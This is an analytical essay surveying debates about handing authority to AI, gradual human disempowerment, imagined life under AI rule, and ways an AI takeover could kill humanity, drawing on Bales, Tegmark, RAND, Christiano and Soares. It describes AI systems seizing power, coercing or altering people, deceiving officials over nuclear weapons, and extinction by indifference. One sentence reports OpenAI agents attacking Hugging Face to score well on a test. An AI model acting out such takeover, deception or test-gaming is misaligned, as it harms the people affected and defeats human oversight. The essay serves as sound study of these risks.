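Some people think humans should give AI systems authority, and their usual example is the self-driving car. According to *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026), supporters argue that once statistics show driverless cars are safer, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, if AI could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any human, refusing to let it do so would be irrational or even unethical, because more people would die each year that humans refused.

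Davidson extends this argument to government. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares their insistence on making the big decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them. If an aligned AI reliably produced the results people wanted, they might even have more effective control than before, just as a patient gets more of what she wants from a good surgeon than from operating on herself. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), would go further and let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

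Teslo first objects to this proviso because it is unclear how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. The comparison with cars doesn't help much, because engineers can count crashes over millions of journeys and a regulator can order an unsafe model off the road. A civilisation that gives a superintelligence authority over everything gets only one trial, and if it goes badly, there may be nobody able to end it.

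Teslo also objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have consented to one. This objection would stand even if the AI ruled well. People who govern themselves can make a foolish choice and later reverse it, and under an AI ruler they would be well-kept dependants whose future was no longer theirs to decide. (How much kind rule is worth compared with extinction is a separate question.)

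A further difficulty is that calling an AI "aligned" leaves open whom it is aligned to. Kulveit argued in his exchange with Davidson that if government AIs served the state in general, humans would end up approving decisions without making any. If the AIs served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship.

Some people expect a handover without wanting one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will take charge of institutions a "silent consensus". In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable,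 not because they think it is good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus, and repeated the case in November in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from the lecture. A widespread belief that handover is inevitable could help bring it about, because people who hold it have little reason to prepare an alternative.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 Mills reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Some employees agreed that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

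It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But Mills noted that Amodei had also described many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

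Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals had already spoken against handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

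Amodei replied within hours that he did not believe humans should surrender their free will to AI, and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but distinguished this from letting AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that more AI autonomy was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save many lives. He also said that society might need to limit AI's role in building new AI, and to slow some deployments so that people could adjust to losing their jobs. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios told Castro that it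 stood by its report.

Amodei denied a stronger claim than the one Mills had reported about his employees. The original article's headline was about surrendering free will, but its text attributed a weaker view to people at Anthropic, that humans should give up *some* decisions. Amodei's denial makes his own position clear but leaves open how many of his staff disagree with him. Amodei, Altman and Wang all gave the same answer to the main question, whether AI should govern society.

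The distinction between governing and completing a task works well for a car but less well inside a government, where one AI might choose which tax returns to audit, another might draft the budget, and a third might rule on asylum claims. Each job is a task with a beginning and an end, but together they make up much of what a government does. A country could therefore follow Amodei's rule against AI government at every step and still drift into gradual disempowerment.

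On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond rejecting handover and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan would require safeguards before each increase in capability. The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the public should have had a say much earlier. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build AI that replaces human labour at all, and that nobody has voted on this. Lovely was addressing Amodei, but the objection also applies to OpenAI and Meta.

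### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people also permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it.

Gradual disempowerment could remove those means one at a time. After two generations without human engineers or judges, a country that wanted to stop using AI might have nobody able to do their work. Strikes would no longer hurt anyone powerful, and automated security forces could break up a revolt before it spread. A country that gave up AI alone would probably become poorer and weaker than its neighbours, which is why Kulveit and colleagues consider international coordination essential. People might not even want to give it up, if they had grown up in a culture that taught them AI rule was natural.

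In a handover, people could try to protect themselves with a clause that let them withdraw the AI's authority. They could enforce it as long as humans still commanded enough of the army, the courts and the power supply. After that, it would work only if the AI chose to honour it. A well-aligned AI might do so, and a handover to such an AI could be easier to reverse than gradual disempowerment, in which there may be no single system to ask for control back.

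People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control over AI systems matters only insofar as it helps people achieve goals such as getting food, shelter and company.

In their account, people need four things to stay in control. They must be able to choose and revise their goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. They need enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and the parts of the system they rely on must not work against one another. AI could damage any of these without seeking power. Suppose every supermarket chain lets an AI order its stock, and the AIs react to one another's orders so quickly that half the country's shelves are empty by the weekend.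 The public has lost control of its food supply and officials cannot trace the cause, even though every AI has done its job as specified and none has gained control.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something similar on a larger scale. He worries that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, even though no machine has attacked anyone. People would have lost one of the four requirements, the ability to sense what is happening, and their decisions would be guesses.

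Chin and colleagues acknowledge that, under this broad definition, people have been losing control for a long time. They treat control as a matter of degree, which one group can lose while another keeps it, so a weekend of empty shelves doesn't mean that humanity is losing control of civilisation. If such failures became general and permanent, humanity would be disempowered without living under AI rule. Repairing the damage might be very hard, but no superintelligence would be trying to stop people from doing it.

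## What life under AI rule could be like

People who had lost control of civilisation might still have comfortable homes and interesting lives, or they might have neither, depending on which kinds of power they had lost. Bales asks how AI power would lead to each of his three forms of disempowerment: domination (illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people can no longer build good lives) and disenfranchisement (humans have no say in where civilisation goes).

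### From AI power to human disempowerment

Bales thinks AIs could gain power without humans losing any, and that treating power as a fixed stock confuses two meanings of the word. Power *over* people is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, and whoever holds it illegitimately disempowers somebody else. Power *to* do things can grow for everyone at once. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and her patients get well, so all of them can do more than before. The usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power is that it would help them achieve their goals. That reason concerns power to do things, so it takes a further argument to show that humans would lose by it.

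Bales gives two reasons an AI might control people. It could use their labour, and it could stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Both reasons apply only if the AI's abilities fall within a limited range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak AI couldn't control people, while a sufficiently strong one would gain little from their work and face little threat from them. AI should pass through this zone if its abilities grow steadily, but may skip it if they jump.

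The argument is strongest if force is also more effective than trade. As long as people could still retaliate, perhaps with help from AIs they controlled or from rival AIs, an AI might do better to hire people than to use force against them.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI that paid its workers well would be dominating them. Some think it would not, because the workers benefit. Bales favours the view that it would, because the AI would be paying them for its own purposes and not for their sake. A stricter view, which he traces to the philosopher Philip Pettit, is that a ruler who is able to control people illegitimately dominates them, even without ever using that power. On that view, almost any AI powerful enough to take over, even a kind one, would dominate people.

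An AI could incapacitate people in two ways. It might control them and work them to exhaustion or punish the slightest interference. Or it might have no interest in controlling them but take the land, energy and materials they need. The Goldilocks zone doesn't affect the second route, since an AI may want farmland even if the farmers are neither useful nor a threat to it.

Both routes are more likely if the AI has what Bales calls a broadly scoped goal, one that covers long periods and large scales. He gives the example of an AI that trades stocks. It needs very few resources to advise on one particular trade within the next minute, but it can always use more if its goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. Large numbers of modest systems might also deprive people of what they need, even though each takes only a little.

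Disenfranchisement also depends largely on AIs having broadly scoped goals. An AI with a vast, long-term goal would have reason to direct as much of civilisation as possible towards it, while one that advises on a stock trade has no reason to steer civilisation for the next thousand years. Bales allows for an exception if seizing control were easy enough, because a coalition of AIs with modest goals might then agree to do it and use civilisation to serve all their goals at once.

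Bales also describes a mild form of disenfranchisement, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way. People might govern themselves and live well, but they would have no say in nearly all of what civilisation did. AIs might accept this division because they cared slightly about people, or because humans had kept weapons so destructive that taking Earth would not be worth the risk. He leaves it somewhat open whether this should count as disempowerment at all.

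Bales thinks radical disempowerment would require extreme power, and therefore AIs that are far more capable than people, have broadly scoped goals and pursue them without limit. He grants that the case for expecting human disempowerment would be relatively strong if AIs were like this, but he doesn't think existing arguments establish that they will be. The claim about capability has become easier to accept since he first circulated the paper in April 2024, but the claim about goals is still open. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had the narrow goal of doing well on a test, although they went to remarkable lengths for it.

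### Six conditions

The table applies Bales's three forms of disempowerment to six conditions in which people might live under AI rule.

| Condition | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind guardianship | Yes, if the ability to coerce is enough; otherwise disputed | Slight under a generous guardian, severe under an overprotective one | Yes |
| Confinement in a reserve | Yes | Partial, since people are safe and fed but cannot leave | Yes |
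| Survival on a small share of resources | Not in practice, if the AIs leave people alone | Depends on the size of the share | Yes, outside the share |
| Human labour put to use | Yes if the AI forces people to work; disputed if it pays them | Depends on the hours and the pay | Usually |
| Minds altered to approve of their rulers | Yes | Yes, if a good life has to be one's own choice | In effect, even if people still vote |
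| Existence only as digital copies | Yes, if AIs run the computers | Depends on how the AIs treat the copies | Yes, unless the copies gain power themselves |

People lose their say over civilisation in nearly every row, so disenfranchisement does little to distinguish the conditions. They differ enormously in how far people are incapacitated, which would matter most to the people living in them.

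### Guardians

In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots called humanoids follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They keep people safe but leave them with nothing to do. They begin peacefully, offering every home a free trial, putting their competitors out of business and asking owners to sign over their property in exchange for service. When a salesman named Underhill runs a stop light, a humanoid tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings, and that nobody will need the police once everyone is completely supervised.

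In the story, the humanoids sincerely pursue the goal their inventor gave them. He built them after his discovery led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he made sure that nobody could use them for bad purposes. But the goal he chose left out most of what people want besides safety, so the humanoids are misaligned without being hostile.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines an AI "benevolent dictator" that works from a subtle definition of human flourishing, so it doesn't just put everybody on a morphine drip. It ends poverty and disease, and divides Earth into sectors for interests such as learning, art, religion and parties. People can move between sectors, but everyone must wear a bracelet or implant through which the AI can watch, sedate or kill them. It forbids people to harm one another, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence, and limits how many children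 they have.

Most people in this scenario approve of the AI's rule. Some would like more freedom but keep quiet, because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Others find their lives pleasant but pointless. They can climb rocks or rediscover a law of physics, but the AI has already discovered everything they might hope to.

The AI dictator behaves well because the people who built it worked out how to make it want a flourishing human society before giving up control. This is a successful handover rather than a takeover by misaligned AI, which would need some other reason to treat people so well.

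Tegmark's "protector god" also aims at human happiness, but it hides, on the assumption that people need to feel in charge of their own lives. It could have got rid of Hitler in the 1930s by giving him what looked like an ordinary stroke, and it could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way people would put down to luck. To stay hidden, it lets some preventable suffering happen and withholds much of its technology. People would hold elections and write constitutions without knowing that an AI could overrule them. They would have more everyday freedom than the dictator's subjects but less chance of objecting to their ruler, since many would doubt that it existed.

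### Workers, exhibits and small landowners

In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an AI rules by threats. The United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles, and Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles, and the governments hurriedly reconnect them. Colossus then offers humanity a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied dead". It orders the execution of the programmers who tried to overload it, and it uses two missiles to kill thousands of people as punishment for a secret attempt to disarm it. It also plans a larger computer complex on Crete, whose 500,000 inhabitants will have to leave.

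The film assumes that Colossus still has its original goal of defence, which it has stretched into ending all war. Colossus is also in Bales's Goldilocks zone. It can destroy cities, but it needs Soviet agents to kill a scientist and governments to re-aim their missiles, and it has good reason to fear the people trying to disarm it. A superintelligence with its own factories and robots would have much less reason to threaten anyone.

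An AI could also use human labour without any of this, by getting rich and employing people on ordinary terms. Bales thinks this could even make it easier for those people to build good lives.

Tegmark's "zookeeper" AI has no work for people but keeps some of them as a curiosity, much as humans keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. Doing so takes few of its resources. People design zoos more for their own enjoyment than for the pandas, so Tegmark expects human life in the AI's zoo to be less fulfilling than it could be. The AI would provide food, safety and enough variety to keep the humans interesting to watch. It might keep only a minimal breeding population. Humanity would survive even if the AI kept 10,000 people in a reserve and killed the other eight billion.

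People might do better if they owned some land and energy. In Tegmark's "libertarian utopia", many superintelligent AIs share Earth with humans and respect everybody's property. Compared with humans, the AIs are far richer than Bill Gates is compared with a homeless beggar, but the inhabitants of human-only zones are still materially better off than most people today. In the mixed zones, many landowners sell the AIs a small part of their land in return for a permanent income. The AIs don't give orders to the human-only zones, whose inhabitants have no influence on what the AIs do elsewhere. The scenario assumes only that the AIs have agreed to protect property, including humans' property, not that they care about people.

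### Altered minds and digital copies

People would be easier for an AI to rule if they wanted whatever it wanted. Bales notes that AIs could influence civilisation indirectly by shaping human beliefs and preferences. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, but thinks it raises similar issues. The table's assessment is a little harsher than his, because if an AI has decided what voters want, their votes give them very little influence of their own.

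In Williamson's story, the inventor tries to destroy the humanoids' central brain and fails. They operate on him, and he comes back with no memory of his former life, saying that he is happy. Some of Tegmark's milder rulers alter minds too. His protector god erases people's knowledge that it exists. His "gatekeeper", an AI whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, might delete researchers' memories of their progress.

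Once an AI can alter people to make them content, their approval is no longer evidence that it rules well. Most subjects of Tegmark's dictator are content, which counts strongly in its favour if they formed their opinions freely. But an outside observer could not easily tell whether they had, or whether the AI had made them content. Severe alteration also blurs the line between AI rule and extinction, since some severely altered people would count as dead under Redwood Research's definition.

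People might also survive only as software, if an AI scanned their brains and ran the scans on computers. Tegmark describes attractions of this life, such as being able to back yourself up, move instantly between computers and borrow a robot body when you want to fly. But whoever ran the computers could pause, edit or delete the uploaded minds. Tegmark points out that a vindictive psychopath could copy an enemy's mind and torture it in a virtual world, more intensely and for longer than a physical body could stand.

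He also wonders whether an advanced civilisation would bother to run many of these minds. People can still run spreadsheet programs from the 1980s, but few are interested enough to do so, and a superintelligence might find an uploaded human about as interesting as a simulated snail. It might keep a few representative examples and leave them switched off most of the time.

Whether such copies would count as survivors depends on the definition of extinction. Under the biological definition that Sienicki and Sienicki use, humanity would be extinct if no human bodies remained, even if there were billions of digital minds. Redwood Research would not call this extinction if everyone had freely agreed to be scanned.

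### How long each arrangement would last

An AI that values people only for their labour will keep using them only while their work is worth at least what they cost to support. People could still be useful after AI is better at every job, because an AI with more work than it could handle might pay them to do some of it. But people need food and space. Suppose a worker produces goods worth $20 a day and lives off land that would bring in $50 a day if it were covered with solar panels. An AI that cared only about output would choose the panels. Forcing her to work for nothing wouldn't change that, because she would still need the land for food.

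An Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, includes a more hopeful comparison with bees. Humans are much stronger than bees but have good reason to look after them, because pollination is hard to replace. An AI might likewise keep people because they are useful, or in case they become useful later. The comparison holds only while the AI has no easier way to get what people provide, and a superintelligence could probably invent one. If it kept people only in case they became useful, it would need far fewer than eight billion of them.

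Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that even a greedy superintelligence might not take everything from people. If people can flee from one superintelligence to another, competition limits how much each can take. If a single AI rules everywhere, it acts as a "rational autocrat" and takes less now because it will benefit from what people produce later. Similarly, a ruler who takes half of every harvest gets more in the long run than one who also takes the seed corn. Even an AI with no long-term stake might trade instead of stealing, because people could refuse to produce anything more for it.

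People are worse off in each of Thompson's three cases than in the one before. All three appear to depend on human output being worth something to the AI. None would give much protection once the AI could produce more than people do from the land and energy they use.

An AI that people could neither help nor threaten would no longer have much reason to control them. Bales suggests that it might then leave them alone, particularly if its goals were narrow. But it would also have one less reason not to harm them. The end of forced labour could therefore lead to freedom or starvation, depending on the AI.

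A reserve doesn't depend on human labour, but it does depend on the AI wanting actual living humans. An AI that was curious about human behaviour might learn all it wanted and then have no further use for the reserve, or find that simulations were cheaper. An AI that kept people for entertainment might breed more entertaining ones, as people turned wolves into pugs. The website for a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the comparison with conservation in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site. It treats the wish to preserve nature as a quirk of human psychology, and predicts that an AI would have strange and complicated desires of its own. Human conservation isn't all that reliable either, since governments have shrunk nature reserves when they wanted the oil or timber. (An AI might have better reasons than curiosity for sparing people,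 and the zookeeper scenario doesn't consider them.)

Kind guardianship looks more stable, because a guardian whose goal is human welfare can't achieve it without humans. The danger is how it defines welfare. An AI that has to keep people safe and happy may find that surgery achieves this more reliably than good government does, as the humanoids did. Tegmark's dictator avoids such shortcuts only because its builders anticipated the problem.

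People living on a small share of resources would need the AIs to keep respecting their claim to it. Tegmark doubts that several superintelligences would stay in balance for thousands of years, since they might merge, or the smartest might take over. He also asks why AIs would respect the property of people they didn't need. Weapons would protect a human territory only until the AIs found a way to disable them. Even AIs that honoured every contract could end up with most of the land, because they would be extremely persuasive. Someone firmly opposed to technology might still sell them a field to save a sick child.

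Finally, the human population might dwindle even if no AI displaced people. Tegmark notes that educated, entertained and busy populations tend to have few children, which could end humanity in a few thousand years. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the last, eight billion people would shrink to about 80,000 after 40 generations, or roughly 1,200 years. An AI that valued humanity's survival could encourage larger families, but one that merely left people alone would have no reason to.

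## How everyone could die

A falling birth rate would take a thousand years or more to end humanity. Most warnings about AI concern killing instead. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts these scenarios by who intends the killing: a state, a company or other institution, a few individuals, an AI, or nobody.

Whether the killing comes before or after a takeover matters just as much, because people can still hide from, fight or switch off an AI that doesn't yet hold power.

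### Without a takeover

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

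RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or changes to the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, gives three ways AI might lead to a nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in its launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. RAND found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. The nine nuclear powers have just over 12,000 warheads, too few to target everybody or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

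The RAND team worried more about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought engineered pathogens could probably kill an even larger share, and that AI could help spread them quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would then have to reach them or kill them another way. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, and could not rule it out.

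The RAND team concluded that people would survive an acceleration of ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, but found it unclear how AI would play a key role. An AI that tried this would have to produce these gases on an enormous scale and hide the production from international monitoring.

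RAND concluded that an AI would fail to exterminate humanity unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The last requirement arises because an attack that destroyed society would still leave survivors. The AI would have to keep killing after the engineers who ran its power stations were dead. In the study's disease scenario, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down before the AI could kill everyone.

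Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard but not impossible. He adds that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That seems right for the methods they studied, which are all attacks of some kind. The team acknowledges that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population could die in the next natural disaster.

Critch and Tsimerman describe a slower way to die in which nobody intends to kill humanity. In their story, robots win legal rights and join the workforce. Eventually they do nearly all the world's work and most of its buying, and they outnumber human voters. Landowners in one region after another find that a field earns more with solar panels than with wheat. Food runs short, and people protest, but they have no economic or political power left. Some revolt, and machines kill them. Most of the others starve within a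 few years after farming ends.

In this scenario, gradual disempowerment ends in mass death. It depends only on the last of RAND's four abilities, but it requires farming to end almost everywhere within a few years, including on land whose owners eat what they grow. Even then, "most remaining humans" die, rather than all of them. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to include the killing of almost everyone, so an omnicide in their sense could fall short of extinction.

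Two of the stories in which people do the killing also leave some people alive. In one, countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically whenever a rival crosses a line, and a small clash grows into a war that the drones keep fighting while the countries' populations die. In the other, a robotics company at war with governments vaccinates its staff and then releases a pathogen, hoping to bargain for their safety.

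### The difficulty of killing everyone

Forecasters raised many of RAND's objections three years earlier. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated various risks to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists the teams' arguments. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, and many forecasters thought even this nearly impossible. They pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that roughly ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the rest of the world. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would have little reason to fear such people, and one that wanted raw materials would gain too little from their bodies to search every jungle village for them. One team compared the tribes to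 raccoons, which an AI at war with humanity would have no reason to exterminate.

The argument that some people would survive in remote places is a good one against an AI that has to hunt them down, but much weaker against an AI that changes the planet. Some of the forecasters suggested that an AI might cool the Earth because computers run better in the cold, or remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. Without oxygen, people in even the most remote villages would die without the AI having to find them.

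Other forecasters pointed out that people would defend themselves. An AI that decided to kill everyone would first need chips, mines and robots, and while it was trying to get them, the United States, China, Russia and other countries could attack it with their full military strength. This assumes that those countries still control their armed forces.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that raises awareness of such risks, challenged that assumption in its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody in a country. Its example is the Netherlands, which had nine million people and surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers also died in the invasion, but the total was still a tiny share of the population. The Observatory argued that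 an AI could likewise take control while killing relatively few people, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

A commenter complained that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone. The Observatory answered that control makes killing easier by definition. A ruler can order one part of the population to kill another, and past genocides have needed only simple technology. An AI that had permanently taken over would also have billions of years to kill everyone.

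The reply removes most of RAND's practical obstacles. An AI in control wouldn't have to hide a chemical plant from inspectors, and it could wait until robots had replaced its human maintainers. But the reply doesn't give the AI a reason to kill everyone, which is RAND's first requirement. The Dutch example shows why motive matters. The Nazi occupiers had power over the whole population, but who died depended on what they wanted. They and their collaborators murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, while most other Dutch people survived.

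In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks studying why sceptics and worried experts disagreed so much about AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the main reasons was that they disagreed about whether killing all humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the fact that, on most continents, many large mammals went extinct after humans arrived.

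The mammals are a useful example because the hunters who killed them had only simple weapons and probably no plan to exterminate anything. But many smaller and faster-breeding species survived the same hunters. People are scattered and adaptable, which makes them more like the survivors, but they would face an opponent much further ahead of them than the hunters were of the mammoths.

### During a takeover

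An AI might kill large numbers of people to win. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this motive is especially plausible for weak AIs. A weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then have to carry out the threat. It might also be unable to reliably stop people from resisting without killing them.

A very powerful AI would have much less need to kill people. It could watch everyone, disarm them and defend its own machines using a negligible share of its resources. Similarly, one nervous police officer facing an armed crowd may shoot, while fifty with shields and a water cannon can usually clear the street without killing anyone. So the takeovers that AIs only barely win could kill the most people.

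A weak AI would find it hardest to kill everyone. If it still depended on people to run power stations and make chips, killing them all would destroy it too. It would also leave no one to obey the AI's threats. Mass killing during a takeover is therefore more likely to leave a much smaller, frightened population than no survivors. The exception would be an AI that had enough robots to do without people but couldn't yet control people safely.

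Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. An AI with no rivals loses almost nothing by expanding a little more slowly to keep Earth habitable, since the stars will still be there a month later, but an AI at war may lose everything if it slows down. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to keep the climate bearable. It will then have half as many factories and weapons as its rival for as long as they grow at the same rate. Neither AI can safely pause unless it trusts the other to do the same, so they might destroy the climate or seize the farmland even if both would have preferred to leave people alone.

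Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage, which would keep any fighting short. The underlying disagreement is about how AI progress will go, because Christiano's argument requires several AIs of similar strength.

Peace between the AIs wouldn't necessarily save people either. Another commenter imagined AIs dividing up the universe among themselves and leaving humanity out of the negotiations. A third compared AIs to the colonial powers, which conquered much of the world even though they constantly fought one another.

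### After a takeover: death by indifference

The best-known argument for extinction, which is older than today's AI systems, assumes that an AI has taken over and is indifferent to people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which describes human bodies as a source of "conveniently located atoms" and adds that people depend on many other local resources that an AI could use. It also quotes Sam Altman, who wrote before he co-founded OpenAI that the probable danger was an AI that didn't care much about people either way and wiped them out while trying to do something else.

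Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else", but most of his argument is about energy. Plants and animals contain a lot of it, and an AI could burn them to think faster or to launch its spacecraft sooner. It could also surround the sun with machines that collect all its light (a Dyson sphere), and Earth would then freeze. This would kill people even if the AI wanted nothing from them and never noticed them.

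Killing people for materials or energy is among the less convincing of these mechanisms. All living people together weigh around 400 million tonnes, and the world pours more concrete than that in a week, so an AI short of materials would have far better sources. Living things would also provide little energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, an AI that burned every forest on Earth would gain about ten days' worth of sunlight, which Christiano calls a rounding error.

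He thinks pollution and heat from rapid industrialisation are a much more important cause of death than a Dyson sphere, and easier to believe in. A rough calculation shows why. People now use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose AI-run industry starts at today's level and doubles its energy use every year, drawing on fusion or on sunlight collected in space. After six years, its waste heat would warm the planet about as much as all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. After 12 or 13 years, it would equal the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and the average temperature would be heading for about 50°C above today's.

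An AI could prevent this by moving its factories into space or growing more slowly, which might be a very small sacrifice. Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI wouldn't make even a small sacrifice, because it would get nothing in return.

AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* explains why a takeover is much more dangerous than an ordinary disaster. A pandemic or a nuclear war strikes once, and the survivors can rebuild. An AI that took over for its own purposes would stay in control and keep changing the world to serve those purposes. People might survive its first factories and mines, but they would also have to survive everything it built over the next thousand years. It could end human life by changing the air, covering the land or capturing the sun's output, and it would have no reason to do only one of these.

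The same reply applies to the forecasters who relied on uncontacted tribes surviving. Even if an AI ignored the tribes, they would be safe from it only as long as it didn't change the forest, the rainfall or the temperature.

Soares also argues that an AI could have a reason to kill people even if it didn't need Earth's resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He argues that killing them would be easier than watching them forever, particularly if they kept trying to get around the surveillance.

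The argument that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival seems weaker than the argument about industry. People can't build a superintelligence in secret without chips and electricity, so an AI that controlled both would need to do little more than keep that control to prevent a rival. One commenter calculated that several superintelligent guards for each human being would not cost much compared with feeding the human. The fear of a rival would matter most soon after a takeover, when the AI's control was still weak. AISafety.info concedes that people might later pose no threat, but notes that by then they would also be extremely easy to kill.

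### Asteroids, cows and horses

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would use Earth's resources as well as the asteroids', as long as it gained more from Earth than it used up in the extraction. The abundance of energy and materials elsewhere in the universe wouldn't change this, just as a company that opens a large mine in Australia doesn't close a profitable small one in Wales. The AI would also be starting on Earth, where it would need materials to build its first spacecraft.

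When people point out that humans haven't wiped out cows despite being far more intelligent, Soares replies that we aren't yet skilled enough to turn a cow's materials into anything more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow good, cheap beef, the number of cows may collapse. Similarly, an AI might trade with people until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that worked without pay.

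One commenter doubted that this kind of atom-by-atom construction will ever be practical, however intelligent the builder is. That is a fair objection to the claim about rearranging people, but an AI could stop trading with people without such technology if it had robots that did the same work for less.

Soares uses the horse as an example of what happens then. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors replaced them. Owners bred fewer and sent many to slaughter because they no longer needed the animals, not because they hated them.

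Soares acknowledges the natural objection that horses are not extinct. He says the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. An AI wouldn't kill people if it enjoyed having them around more than it enjoyed whatever else it could make from the same materials. He thinks nobody knows how to give an AI this kind of affection, and that making it care even a little is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

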